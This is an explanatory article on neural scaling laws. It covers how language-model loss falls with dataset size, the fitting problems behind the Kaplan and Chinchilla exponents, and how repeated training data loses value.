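# How neural network performance scales with dataset size, and the theories of why

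## What does it mean for a network's performance to scale with data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets using examples. A network trained on more examples generally makes fewer errors on new ones. Over wide ranges, each doubling of the data cuts the error that more data can remove by about the same fraction. Researchers call such regularities neural scaling laws. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, found them in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then measured them in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers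 use these laws to decide how much data to gather and how large a network to build before they commit to an expensive training run. Researchers have not settled why the laws take this form, or why error falls faster with some kinds of data than with others.

### Loss, tokens and parameters

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows. The average loss over many positions is the cross-entropy, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that assigned every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. A model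 that always assigned the correct token a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of about 2.3 nats.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, finds the direction of change in the parameters that would reduce the loss on that batch most steeply, and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. One full pass through the dataset is called an epoch.

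The training loss is a network's loss on the examples it trains on, and the test loss is its loss on examples kept out of training. For most purposes, the test loss is the one that matters. When a network trains on a small dataset many times, its parameters start to encode quirks of those particular examples, and the training loss keeps falling while the test loss stalls or rises. This is called overfitting, and a common remedy is early stopping, which ends training once the test loss stops improving. Large language models have often avoided overfitting through one-pass training, in which every batch consists of tokens the network hasn't trained on yet. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore use their smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss.

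A network's performance depends on three resources, which are the number of parameters N, the dataset size D in tokens, and the amount of computation C. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about four more, so C ≈ 6ND for one-pass training. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. If any one of the three resources is scarce, adding more of the others soon stops helping. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), a theoretical study of the data exponent, focuses on the data-limited regime, where only the amount of data constrains performance.

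### The power law

The formal object of study is the learning curve, which plots a network's expected loss on new examples against the number of training examples, n. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines each point as an average over all the training sets of size n that could be drawn at random. This averaging takes too much compute for large networks, so a point on a published curve often comes from a single run. The resulting error is modest for language models, where Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between random seeds.

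The usual formula for the curve is a power law with a floor:

L(D) = E + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited data and a perfect model. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural language. Several words could come next equally well, and no predictor can tell which one the writer chose. The excess loss, L − E, is the part that more data can remove. B sets the height of the curve and β, the data exponent, sets its steepness. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log B − β log D, so plotting L − E against D on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −β.

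Multiplying the data by a given factor therefore cuts the excess loss by the same proportion anywhere on the curve. People in industry knew of this pattern long before machine learning researchers did. In 1936, the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of cumulative aircraft output cut the labour per unit by the same fraction (Novikov, 2026, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*).

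Halving the excess loss requires multiplying the amount of data by k = 2^(1/β), because k^(−β) must equal 1/2. A small change in β can therefore change k greatly.

| Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the excess loss | Excess loss removed by doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 7% |
| 0.28 | about 12 times | 18% |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 29% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |

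If the exponent is 0.1, a team training on a billion tokens would need about a trillion to halve its model's excess loss, and about a quadrillion to halve it again.

Exponents from fits with and without the floor E are not directly comparable, because leaving it out changes the fitted exponent. If the formula above is right, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is β multiplied by (L − E)/L. Where the excess, L − E, is a third of the total loss, a true exponent of 0.28 would look like 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor because they saw no sign that their models were approaching one, although they noted that the entropy of language cannot be zero.

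The formula also describes only a middle range of dataset sizes. As D approaches zero, it gives an infinite loss, whereas a real network trained on almost no data does about as badly as guessing. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) lists this among the formula's defects, along with its failure to separate the number of examples processed from the number of distinct examples. The two numbers are the same in one-pass training, but the distinction matters a good deal once data repeat. Learning curves can also take shapes other than a power law. Viering and Loog surveyed decades of them and found exponential curves, and even cases where performance gets worse with more data. They judged the power law no more than "a good candidate" for deep networks, because the early studies had rarely tested it against alternatives.

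### The classical expectation

According to standard results in statistics, error should fall in proportion to either n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), where n is the number of independent examples.

The square root comes from averaging, because the random error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, by the central limit theorem. An estimate of a fair coin's probability of heads will typically be off by 0.05 after 100 tosses and by 0.005 after 10,000. Any measure of error proportional to the distance from the truth falls at the same rate. Similarly, a candidate model's average loss on n training examples differs from its true loss by something of order 1/√n, so the candidate with the lowest training loss may be worse than the true best by about that much. In the classical bound that Novikov sets out, the excess error is at most a constant times √(d/n), plus a small term for the chance that the bound fails, where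 d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how rich the class of candidates is.

If some model in the class makes no errors, the bound improves to about (d ln n)/n. A model with true error rate ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−εn). A model with an error rate well above 1/n therefore almost always makes at least one mistake, which rules it out.

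A more general argument, and the relevant one for cross-entropy, also gives a rate of 1/n. Near the best parameter setting, the loss usually rises with the square of the distance from that setting. Estimated parameters miss the best ones by about 1/√n, so the excess loss is of order 1/n. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, stresses that this holds for any loss with a locally quadratic minimum. Viering and Loog report that Amari and Murata worked out the constant. For a model with d parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, the expected test loss is H₀ + d/2n and the expected training loss is H₀ − d/2n, where H₀ is the best possible loss. Each parameter therefore adds 1/2n to the expected test loss, and a model with 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples has an excess loss of 0.005 nats. Singular learning theory drops the assumption of a quadratic minimum and replaces d/2 with a quantity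 called the learning coefficient.

Real networks improve much more slowly than either rate. Hestness and colleagues found exponents that were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, with language near the bottom of the range and images near the top. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

The measured values do not contradict any theorem. The classical bounds are upper limits for the worst possible data, and for a network with far more parameters than examples they are often too loose to exclude anything. The 1/n argument needs many more examples than parameters, a condition that large networks often fail. But neither point explains the measured values. Hutter argued that no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can give an exponent below 1/2 once data are plentiful, and he conjectured that any explanation must assume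 data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something further to learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, wrote that what determines the exponent was still unknown and that no framework could robustly predict it in advance across realistic settings, though they saw recent progress in that direction.

### Three experiments that give different curves

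A plot of loss against data can come from different kinds of experiments, and their exponents are not interchangeable. Kaplan and colleagues ran the three common kinds in one paper and obtained exponents of 0.095 for dataset size, 0.050 for computation and 0.76 for training steps.

To isolate the effect of data, researchers increase the dataset size while keeping the model large enough that it doesn't limit performance. Hestness and colleagues shuffled a large training set and took subsets of it, each roughly twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They searched for the best model for each subset and tested all of them on the same held-out examples. Kaplan and colleagues instead trained one large model, with about 700 million parameters, on fixed subsets of a web corpus, and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. If the model is too small for the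 largest dataset, the curve flattens because of the model's size. In Hestness and colleagues' speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Most theories of the data exponent try to explain the results of experiments that isolate data in this way.

Developers with a fixed computing budget face another problem, since a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Here the experimenter tries many splits between N and D for each budget and keeps the best. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for this purpose and fitted

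L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

in which the extra term is the loss due to limited model size. Minimising this for a fixed product ND gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the two removable terms shrink in step as the budget grows. The excess loss then falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is always a smaller exponent than β. Suppose that α and β both equal 1/3. Halving the excess loss takes 8 times the data and also 8 times the parameters, hence 64 times the computation, and the exponent for computation is 1/6. Someone who mistook that 1/6 for a data exponent would conclude that halving the loss takes 64 times the data.

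The easiest curve to obtain plots loss against training steps for a single run. Viering and Loog reserve the name "training curve" for it, though many researchers call it a learning curve too. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.76 describes this kind of curve. It measures how quickly a model of a given size approaches the lowest loss its size allows when fresh data is always available, so it applies to a different excess from the one in the power law above.

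In one-pass training, the number of steps and the number of tokens grow together, but the loss also depends on the learning rate, so the loss curve from a single run is not a reliable data-scaling curve. Hutter equates the two, on the grounds that if each item appears only once, and batch and model size stay fixed, the curves against data, steps and computation are rescaled copies of one another. In practice, developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which itself reduces the loss. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, needed a separate term for this drop, alongside a power law, to reproduce whole training curves. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changes in the learning rate can reshape the loss curve "in quite arbitrary ways".

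When a schedule lowers the learning rate over 130 billion tokens, the loss partway through is higher than a run planned for that shorter length would have reached. Treating the two losses as equal therefore understates the benefit of training on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this error had helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to recommend, for ten times the computation, a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. With schedules matched to the length of each run, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, by a little over 3 times each. Chinchilla, which followed that rule, used the same computation as the earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and outperformed it on a large range of tasks.

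## How does error fall as the training set grows, in experiments?

Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of processor time to make the first broad measurements of data scaling, and found that the exponent depended on the task. The fits below don't include an error floor, so their exponents describe the total error rather than the excess above a floor.

| Task | Training data | Measure of error | Exponent |
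|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | 0.01% to 4% of the same corpus | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Translating German into English | Up to 130 million tokens in each language | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |
| Transcribing speech | Up to 11,940 hours of audio | Share of characters wrong | 0.30 |
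| Classifying images | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | Share of first guesses wrong | 0.31 |

The exponent depends on the measure of error as well as the task. For the image networks, it was 0.31 when only the first guess counted, 0.35 for cross-entropy, and 0.49 when any of the top five guesses could be correct. Some of the spread in the table may therefore come from differences in how error was measured.

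In the translation experiments, the exponent depended on how model size was chosen. When Hestness and colleagues kept the network fixed at 17 million parameters, the error fell towards a plateau with an exponent of 0.36, and a network of 48 million parameters gave 0.30. When they picked the best model size for each dataset instead, the exponent was 0.128. These results are compatible because the fixed-size exponents describe error above the plateau set by the network's capacity, while 0.128 describes total error. Halving the error above the plateau takes about 7 times as much data at an exponent of 0.36, and halving the total error takes about 225 times as much at 0.128.

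Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. In the image experiments this lasted until there were about 25 images per class, and up to that point the cross-entropy stayed near ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the loss from giving all 1,000 classes equal probability. The power law holds in the middle region. In the last region the error levels off at a floor, which reflects both real unpredictability and defects such as mislabelled examples. None of the real tasks reached this floor, so the team could confirm it only on toy problems.

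### Text, images and video

For large language models, the first careful data-limited curve was that of Kaplan and colleagues. They trained on subsets of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and fitted

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Over that range, the loss predicted by the formula falls from about 4.0 nats to 2.1, and each doubling of the data lowers the total loss by about 6%. A second fit, in which model size also varied, gave a similar exponent, 0.103. This second fit failed only for the smallest dataset, where one epoch took 40 training steps and overfitting began very early.

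At one trillion tokens this formula gives a loss of 1.46 nats, below both floors that researchers later estimated from Chinchilla's training runs (1.69 and 1.82). The comparison is rough because the corpora and vocabularies differ, but it shows why it is risky to extrapolate by a factor of 40 from a fit that has no floor.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added the floor. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated maths problems. Their work is the best evidence that the floor is real, but they mostly varied model size and computation, so their exponents don't measure how error falls with dataset size. If a perfect model is achievable in the limit, the floor should equal the entropy of the data, and the loss above it should equal the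 Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The test was cleanest on photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The floor was about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The error above the floor kept following a power law even when it was a tiny fraction of the total. Estimates of the floor from varying model size and from varying computation were nearly the same, at 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. The two estimates agreed less well for maths problems, at 0.28 and 0.14, possibly because of a training setting called weight decay. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the floor, even with data from GPT-3, the largest language model they had results for.

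### The joint law and its refit

Hoffmann and colleagues did estimate a floor for text. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The fitted law was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Both exponents are below 1/2, the theoretical value that Hoffmann and colleagues used as a benchmark. The data exponent of 0.28 became a standard value for theories of scaling to explain, but it was partly the result of a fitting error.

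Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a published scatter plot, reading the model size and computation from each point's position and the loss from its colour. This gave 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left out five anomalous runs with very little data for their size and obtained

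L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.35 + 2,085 / D^0.37

The standard error of the new data exponent is 0.02, so the original value lies about four standard errors away.

Two mistakes account for the difference. The program fitting the constants averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity it was minimising so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The published exponent had also been rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The reported confidence interval for the growth of the optimal model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was an early sign of a problem. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs.

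At one trillion tokens, the refit lowers the data term from 0.157 to 0.085 nats. The original fit, with its unrounded exponent, gives 410.7 / D^0.2849, where D^0.2849 is about 2,620. Using the rounded exponent would raise the result to 0.179 nats. The refit gives 2,085 / D^0.3658, where D^0.3658 is about 24,500. The table compares the two fits at three dataset sizes, using unrounded constants and assuming a model large enough that its size doesn't matter.

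| Tokens | Data term, original fit | Data term, refit | Total loss, original fit | Total loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.71 | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 1.90 |

The original fit and the refit give nearly the same total loss within the range of the experiments. But at a trillion tokens, the part of the loss that more data could remove is nearly twice as large in the original fit as in the refit. Doubling the data from there would reduce the loss by 0.028 nats according to the original fit and 0.019 according to the refit.

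The constants are also much less certain than the curve. The refit's B of 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293. A larger B can offset a larger exponent β. At 100 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 multiplies D^β by about 1.7, so raising B by the same factor leaves the data term unchanged. The fit is therefore a weaker test of a theory that predicts B or β separately than the smoothness of the curve suggests.

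Hoffmann and colleagues also used two methods that did not rely on this formula, and their results support the refit. Both methods gave a best balance of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, as the refit does, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

The same error can make the choice of corpus look more important than it is. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares two estimates of the optimal model size for Gopher's computing budget. The original formula, fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' corpus, gives 40 billion parameters, while a different method, applied to a public collection of web text called C4, gives 73 billion. But the second method gives 67 billion when applied to Hoffmann and colleagues' corpus, for a budget only a fifth larger, so most of the gap comes from the method rather than the corpus.

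### How the floor changes the exponent

Fits of this kind are fragile because the estimated exponent depends on the floor subtracted from the loss. Suppose the true floor is 1.80 nats, the true exponent is 1/3, and the loss at one billion tokens is 2.60, an excess of 0.80. A thousand times more data cuts the excess tenfold, to 0.08, so the loss at one trillion tokens is 1.88. A researcher who assumes the wrong floor will calculate a different exponent from the same two losses.

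| Assumed floor | Apparent excess at 1 billion tokens | Apparent excess at 1 trillion tokens | Resulting exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1.88 | 0.05 |
| 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1.80 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Setting the floor 0.1 nats too low reduces the fitted exponent from 0.33 to 0.23, so halving the excess loss appears to take about 20 times as much data instead of 8 times. Setting it 0.05 nats too high brings the fitted exponent close to the classical value of 1/2. Of the two Chinchilla fits, the one with the lower floor also has the lower exponent, as in this example.

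A wrong floor can be detected because it makes the slope change as the dataset grows. In this example, a floor of 1.70 gives a slope of 0.28 over the first tenfold increase in data, 0.24 over the second and 0.18 over the third. A careful researcher would notice that change over a thousandfold range, but it would be much harder to see over a tenfold range with losses that vary by 0.02 between random seeds.

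Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the same effect in published results for computation. Before adjusting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.057 for loss against computation, while Chinchilla's constants imply 0.178. Pearce and Song roughly recovered the lower exponent from Chinchilla's own formula by leaving out the floor, counting parameters as Kaplan and colleagues did, and using only the smaller model sizes in their study.

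One way round the problem is to avoid estimating the floor. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models on a grid where each dataset was √2 times larger than the last. For each model size they subtracted the loss on one dataset from the loss on the next smaller one. The floor and the model-size term are the same in both, so they cancel, leaving

B / D^β − B / (√2 D)^β = B (1 − 2^(−β/2)) / D^β

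This difference has the same exponent as the excess itself. On logarithmic axes it was close to a straight line at each model size, which is better evidence for a power law in data than a fit with an adjustable floor. But the differences are small. At 100 billion tokens, the difference is about 0.02 nats according to the Chinchilla refit, roughly the seed-to-seed variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated, so the method requires many runs and little noise.

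### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Researchers also disagree about how to split a computing budget, C, between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the optimal model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as about C^0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to mismatched learning-rate schedules, but later experiments show that these explain little of it.

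In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the earlier result and then changed the set-up one step at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web corpora. The figures below are for the larger corpus, RefinedWeb, and start above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 before correcting for batch size.

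| Set-up | Exponent of optimal model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Computation in the output layer counted | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

When Kaplan and colleagues counted computation, they left out the output layer, which turns a language model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This understates the computation by about 10% for the largest models in the reproduction but by about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend across sizes.

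Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total, so those models needed extra data to finish it. As a result, the optimal amount of data looked too high at small budgets and appeared to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

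The last step in the table fixed a similar problem. With a constant batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Matching the learning rate decay to each run, by contrast, hardly changed the exponent. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 with no decay at all.

Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial loss curves for models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, out of the parameter count. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used.

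Leaving out embeddings makes model size appear to grow faster than it does, because embeddings make up a much larger share of small models. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with a million other parameters has 4.7 million in its embeddings, and one with a billion has 47 million. Going from the first model to the second multiplies the count without embeddings by 1,000 but the full count by about 180. Pearce and Song checked this by training five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

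The two teams agree that incomplete counting at small scale was a major cause of the conflict and that learning-rate decay was not. Pearce and Song attribute most of the conflict to counting, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments it accounts for less than half of the fall from 0.84 to 0.50. Porian and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they changed the training as well as the counting and used much larger models.

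None of this measures the data exponent directly. Under the joint law, the optimal model size grows as C to the power β/(α + β), so the dispute was about the ratio of the two exponents. The optimal number of tokens per parameter changes as C to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so it stays constant whenever the exponents are equal, whether both are 0.2 or both are 0.5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the familiar rule of a constant ratio to α and β being nearly equal.

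### Newer measurements

Work in 2025 and 2026 has challenged the joint formula more than the power law in data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on the original Chinchilla runs. The formula describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but when it is fitted only to the smaller runs and used to predict larger ones, it becomes less accurate as the gap in computation widens.

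Li and colleagues identified a likely cause. Because B and β are constants, the formula assumes that extra data helps models of every size in the same way. In their experiments the benefit varied with model size, so they let both constants depend on N. The resulting law, Farseer, has nine adjustable constants instead of five. Extra constants always improve the fit to known data, but they don't guarantee better predictions. On six configurations outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the older formula. Farseer also predicts that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the computing budget instead of staying near 20.

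If the data exponent depends on model size, a single number such as 0.28 or 0.37 is an average over the models in the experiment. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits both the older formula and Farseer's to the same 117 training runs on computer code. The older formula gives a data exponent of 0.298 and a floor of 0.22 nats. The Farseer fit gives an exponent of about 0.35 for a model with 200 million parameters and about 0.26 for one with a billion, and its floor is zero. The average errors are almost the same, at 1.03% for the older formula and 0.82% for Farseer's.

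We therefore cannot tell from these 117 runs whether code has an irreducible loss. An irreducible loss of exactly zero is implausible, because two competent programmers will often write the next line differently. Extrapolated to an infinitely large model, the Farseer fit also gives a data exponent of zero, so it is better read as an accurate summary of the tested range than as a description of the infinite-model limit, where most theories make their predictions.

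Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted the Chinchilla and Farseer runs with the same data exponent, fixed at 1/3, and found good agreement with both, although they first excluded Chinchilla runs with too little training data. This value lies between the two published Chinchilla exponents, and they derive it from the training procedure, not from the data.

### How far the law has been tested, and where it bends

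These experiments cover a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. Kaplan and colleagues reported trends over eight orders of magnitude in computation and six in model size, but their datasets spanned only three. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs spanned two. Together, the two studies cover 22 million to 500 billion tokens, a little over four orders of magnitude, but they used different corpora and vocabularies, so their results do not form one curve. In the image experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the power law began at about 25 images per class and the data ended at 800, a factor of only 32. Many other smooth curves would look like power laws over so short a range.

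Besides flattening in the guessing region and near the floor, curves bend for several reasons that have little to do with the data. In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, error drifted above the power law at 10% of the corpus for word models and at 2% for character models. The cause was poor tuning, since larger batches and higher learning rates closed much of the gap. Such a bend is easy to mistake for the approach to a floor.

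The joint formula also seems to break down when a model has far too little data for its size. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded include some with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar amounts of computation.

Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curve in the best loss attainable for each computing budget. Straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the points had different slopes, so extrapolating from very small models gave different predictions than extrapolating from larger ones. Their formula does not include this curvature. Porian and colleagues saw some curvature but found that a power law with a floor described their tuned runs fairly well.

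### What changes the exponent

Most changes to the network move the whole curve up or down without altering its slope. Hestness and colleagues compared three recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, on next-word prediction. Two differed only in depth and the third was built substantially differently, yet all three had exponents within about 1% of 0.066. Two quite different speech recognisers also shared an exponent of 0.30. Changing the training algorithm lowered the loss of models that predict the next character by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095.

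Later results for transformers fit this pattern, though they come from experiments on model size and computation. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examines a larger change, from models that write text sequentially to diffusion models, which fill in masked or corrupted text over several passes. The best model size and amount of data grow with computation at similar rates for both kinds, but for a given amount of computation, the diffusion models need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than under Chinchilla's rule.

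The input has a stronger effect on the exponent. Hestness and colleagues trained word and character models on the same corpus and found exponents of 0.066 and 0.094, respectively, though some of that gap could arise because their fitted curves had no floor. Henighan and colleagues included a floor in their image experiments. They kept the photographs and the type of network the same and raised the resolution, which increased the amount of detail to be predicted. The exponent for computation fell from 0.19 at 8 × 8 pixels to 0.16 at 16 × 16 and 0.10 at 32 × 32.

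This contrast is the main empirical reason to look for an explanation of the exponent in the data, but it is not a strict rule. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the exponent can also depend on whether a network learns new internal features during training or roughly keeps its initial ones. Nearly all mainstream networks learn features, so comparisons among them would miss this effect. They add that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

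## Does repeated, selected or synthetic data count as more data?

The power law describes what happens when every token is fresh and comes from the same source as the rest. This condition is increasingly hard for developers of large language models to meet. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the computation spent on training grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, four times the computation calls for twice the data. Developers can repeat the text they have, choose the most useful parts of it, or generate more with a model.

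### Repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured the value of repeated tokens in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4 for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of runs, they fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens and varied only how many tokens were distinct. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens had a loss just 0.5% higher than one of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

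To describe such results, they replaced D in the joint law with an effective amount of data, D′. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the one before. If a model sees U unique tokens once and then repeats them R times,

D′ = U [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R]

When δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* = (1 − δ)/δ

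A fit to 182 runs gave R* ≈ 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. After about 11 repeats, another pass over the data is worth half as much as the same amount of fresh data. However many times the data is repeated, the total is never worth more than 16.4 times the unique data.

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of unique data | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
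| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 16.1 | 0.24 |

Training for four epochs appears to work almost as well as training on the same number of fresh tokens, partly because the data exponent is small. The repeated tokens provide 7% less effective data, but with the exponent of 0.35 that Muennighoff and colleagues used, this raises the data term of the loss by only 2.5%.

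The 6% figure also depends on the full formula's assumption that parameters, as well as tokens, should be discounted when a model is too large for its unique data. This attributes part of the damage from repetition to model size. When the team discounted only the repeated tokens, R* fell to 2.9, so each repeat loses about a quarter of its value. That version fitted the runs only slightly worse, explaining 74% of the variation instead of 78%.

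Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly. For each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they trained one-epoch runs on different amounts of fresh text, then used these to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a run with repeats. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, which fits theories in which training is limited by steps rather than data. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to a half after about 5 epochs for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about 10 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With R* = 15.4 this would take about 25 epochs, and with R* = 2.9 between 5 and 6. The measurements therefore favour the steeper discount, although the models were trained without weight decay, and using weight decay makes repetition less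 harmful.

### When repetition does harm

An effective-data formula cannot describe a loss that rises with more epochs, because D′ never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues saw such rises and removed most of the affected runs before fitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, took another approach. They counted every repeated token at full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting:

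L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · R · N/U

Here D is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, and P is a constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. This version, with its single extra constant, fitted better than the effective-data formula, even on Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs.

Chai and Xiong found nearly the same expression. In their experiments, repeating text instead of using fresh text increased the loss by 0.0203 × (R N/U)^1.07 bits per byte. For a model trained for four epochs on 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, R N/U is 3/5 and the penalty is about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 nats per token. At 16 epochs and the same total number of tokens, R N/U is 12 and the penalty is about 25 times larger.

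The ratio N/U also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique data in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near 4.

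The effect of repeating data depends on the order of the repeats and the type of data, as well as the number of tokens. Replaying each portion of the data many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition also harmed models trained on code more than those trained on prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while one trained on books was still at its minimum.

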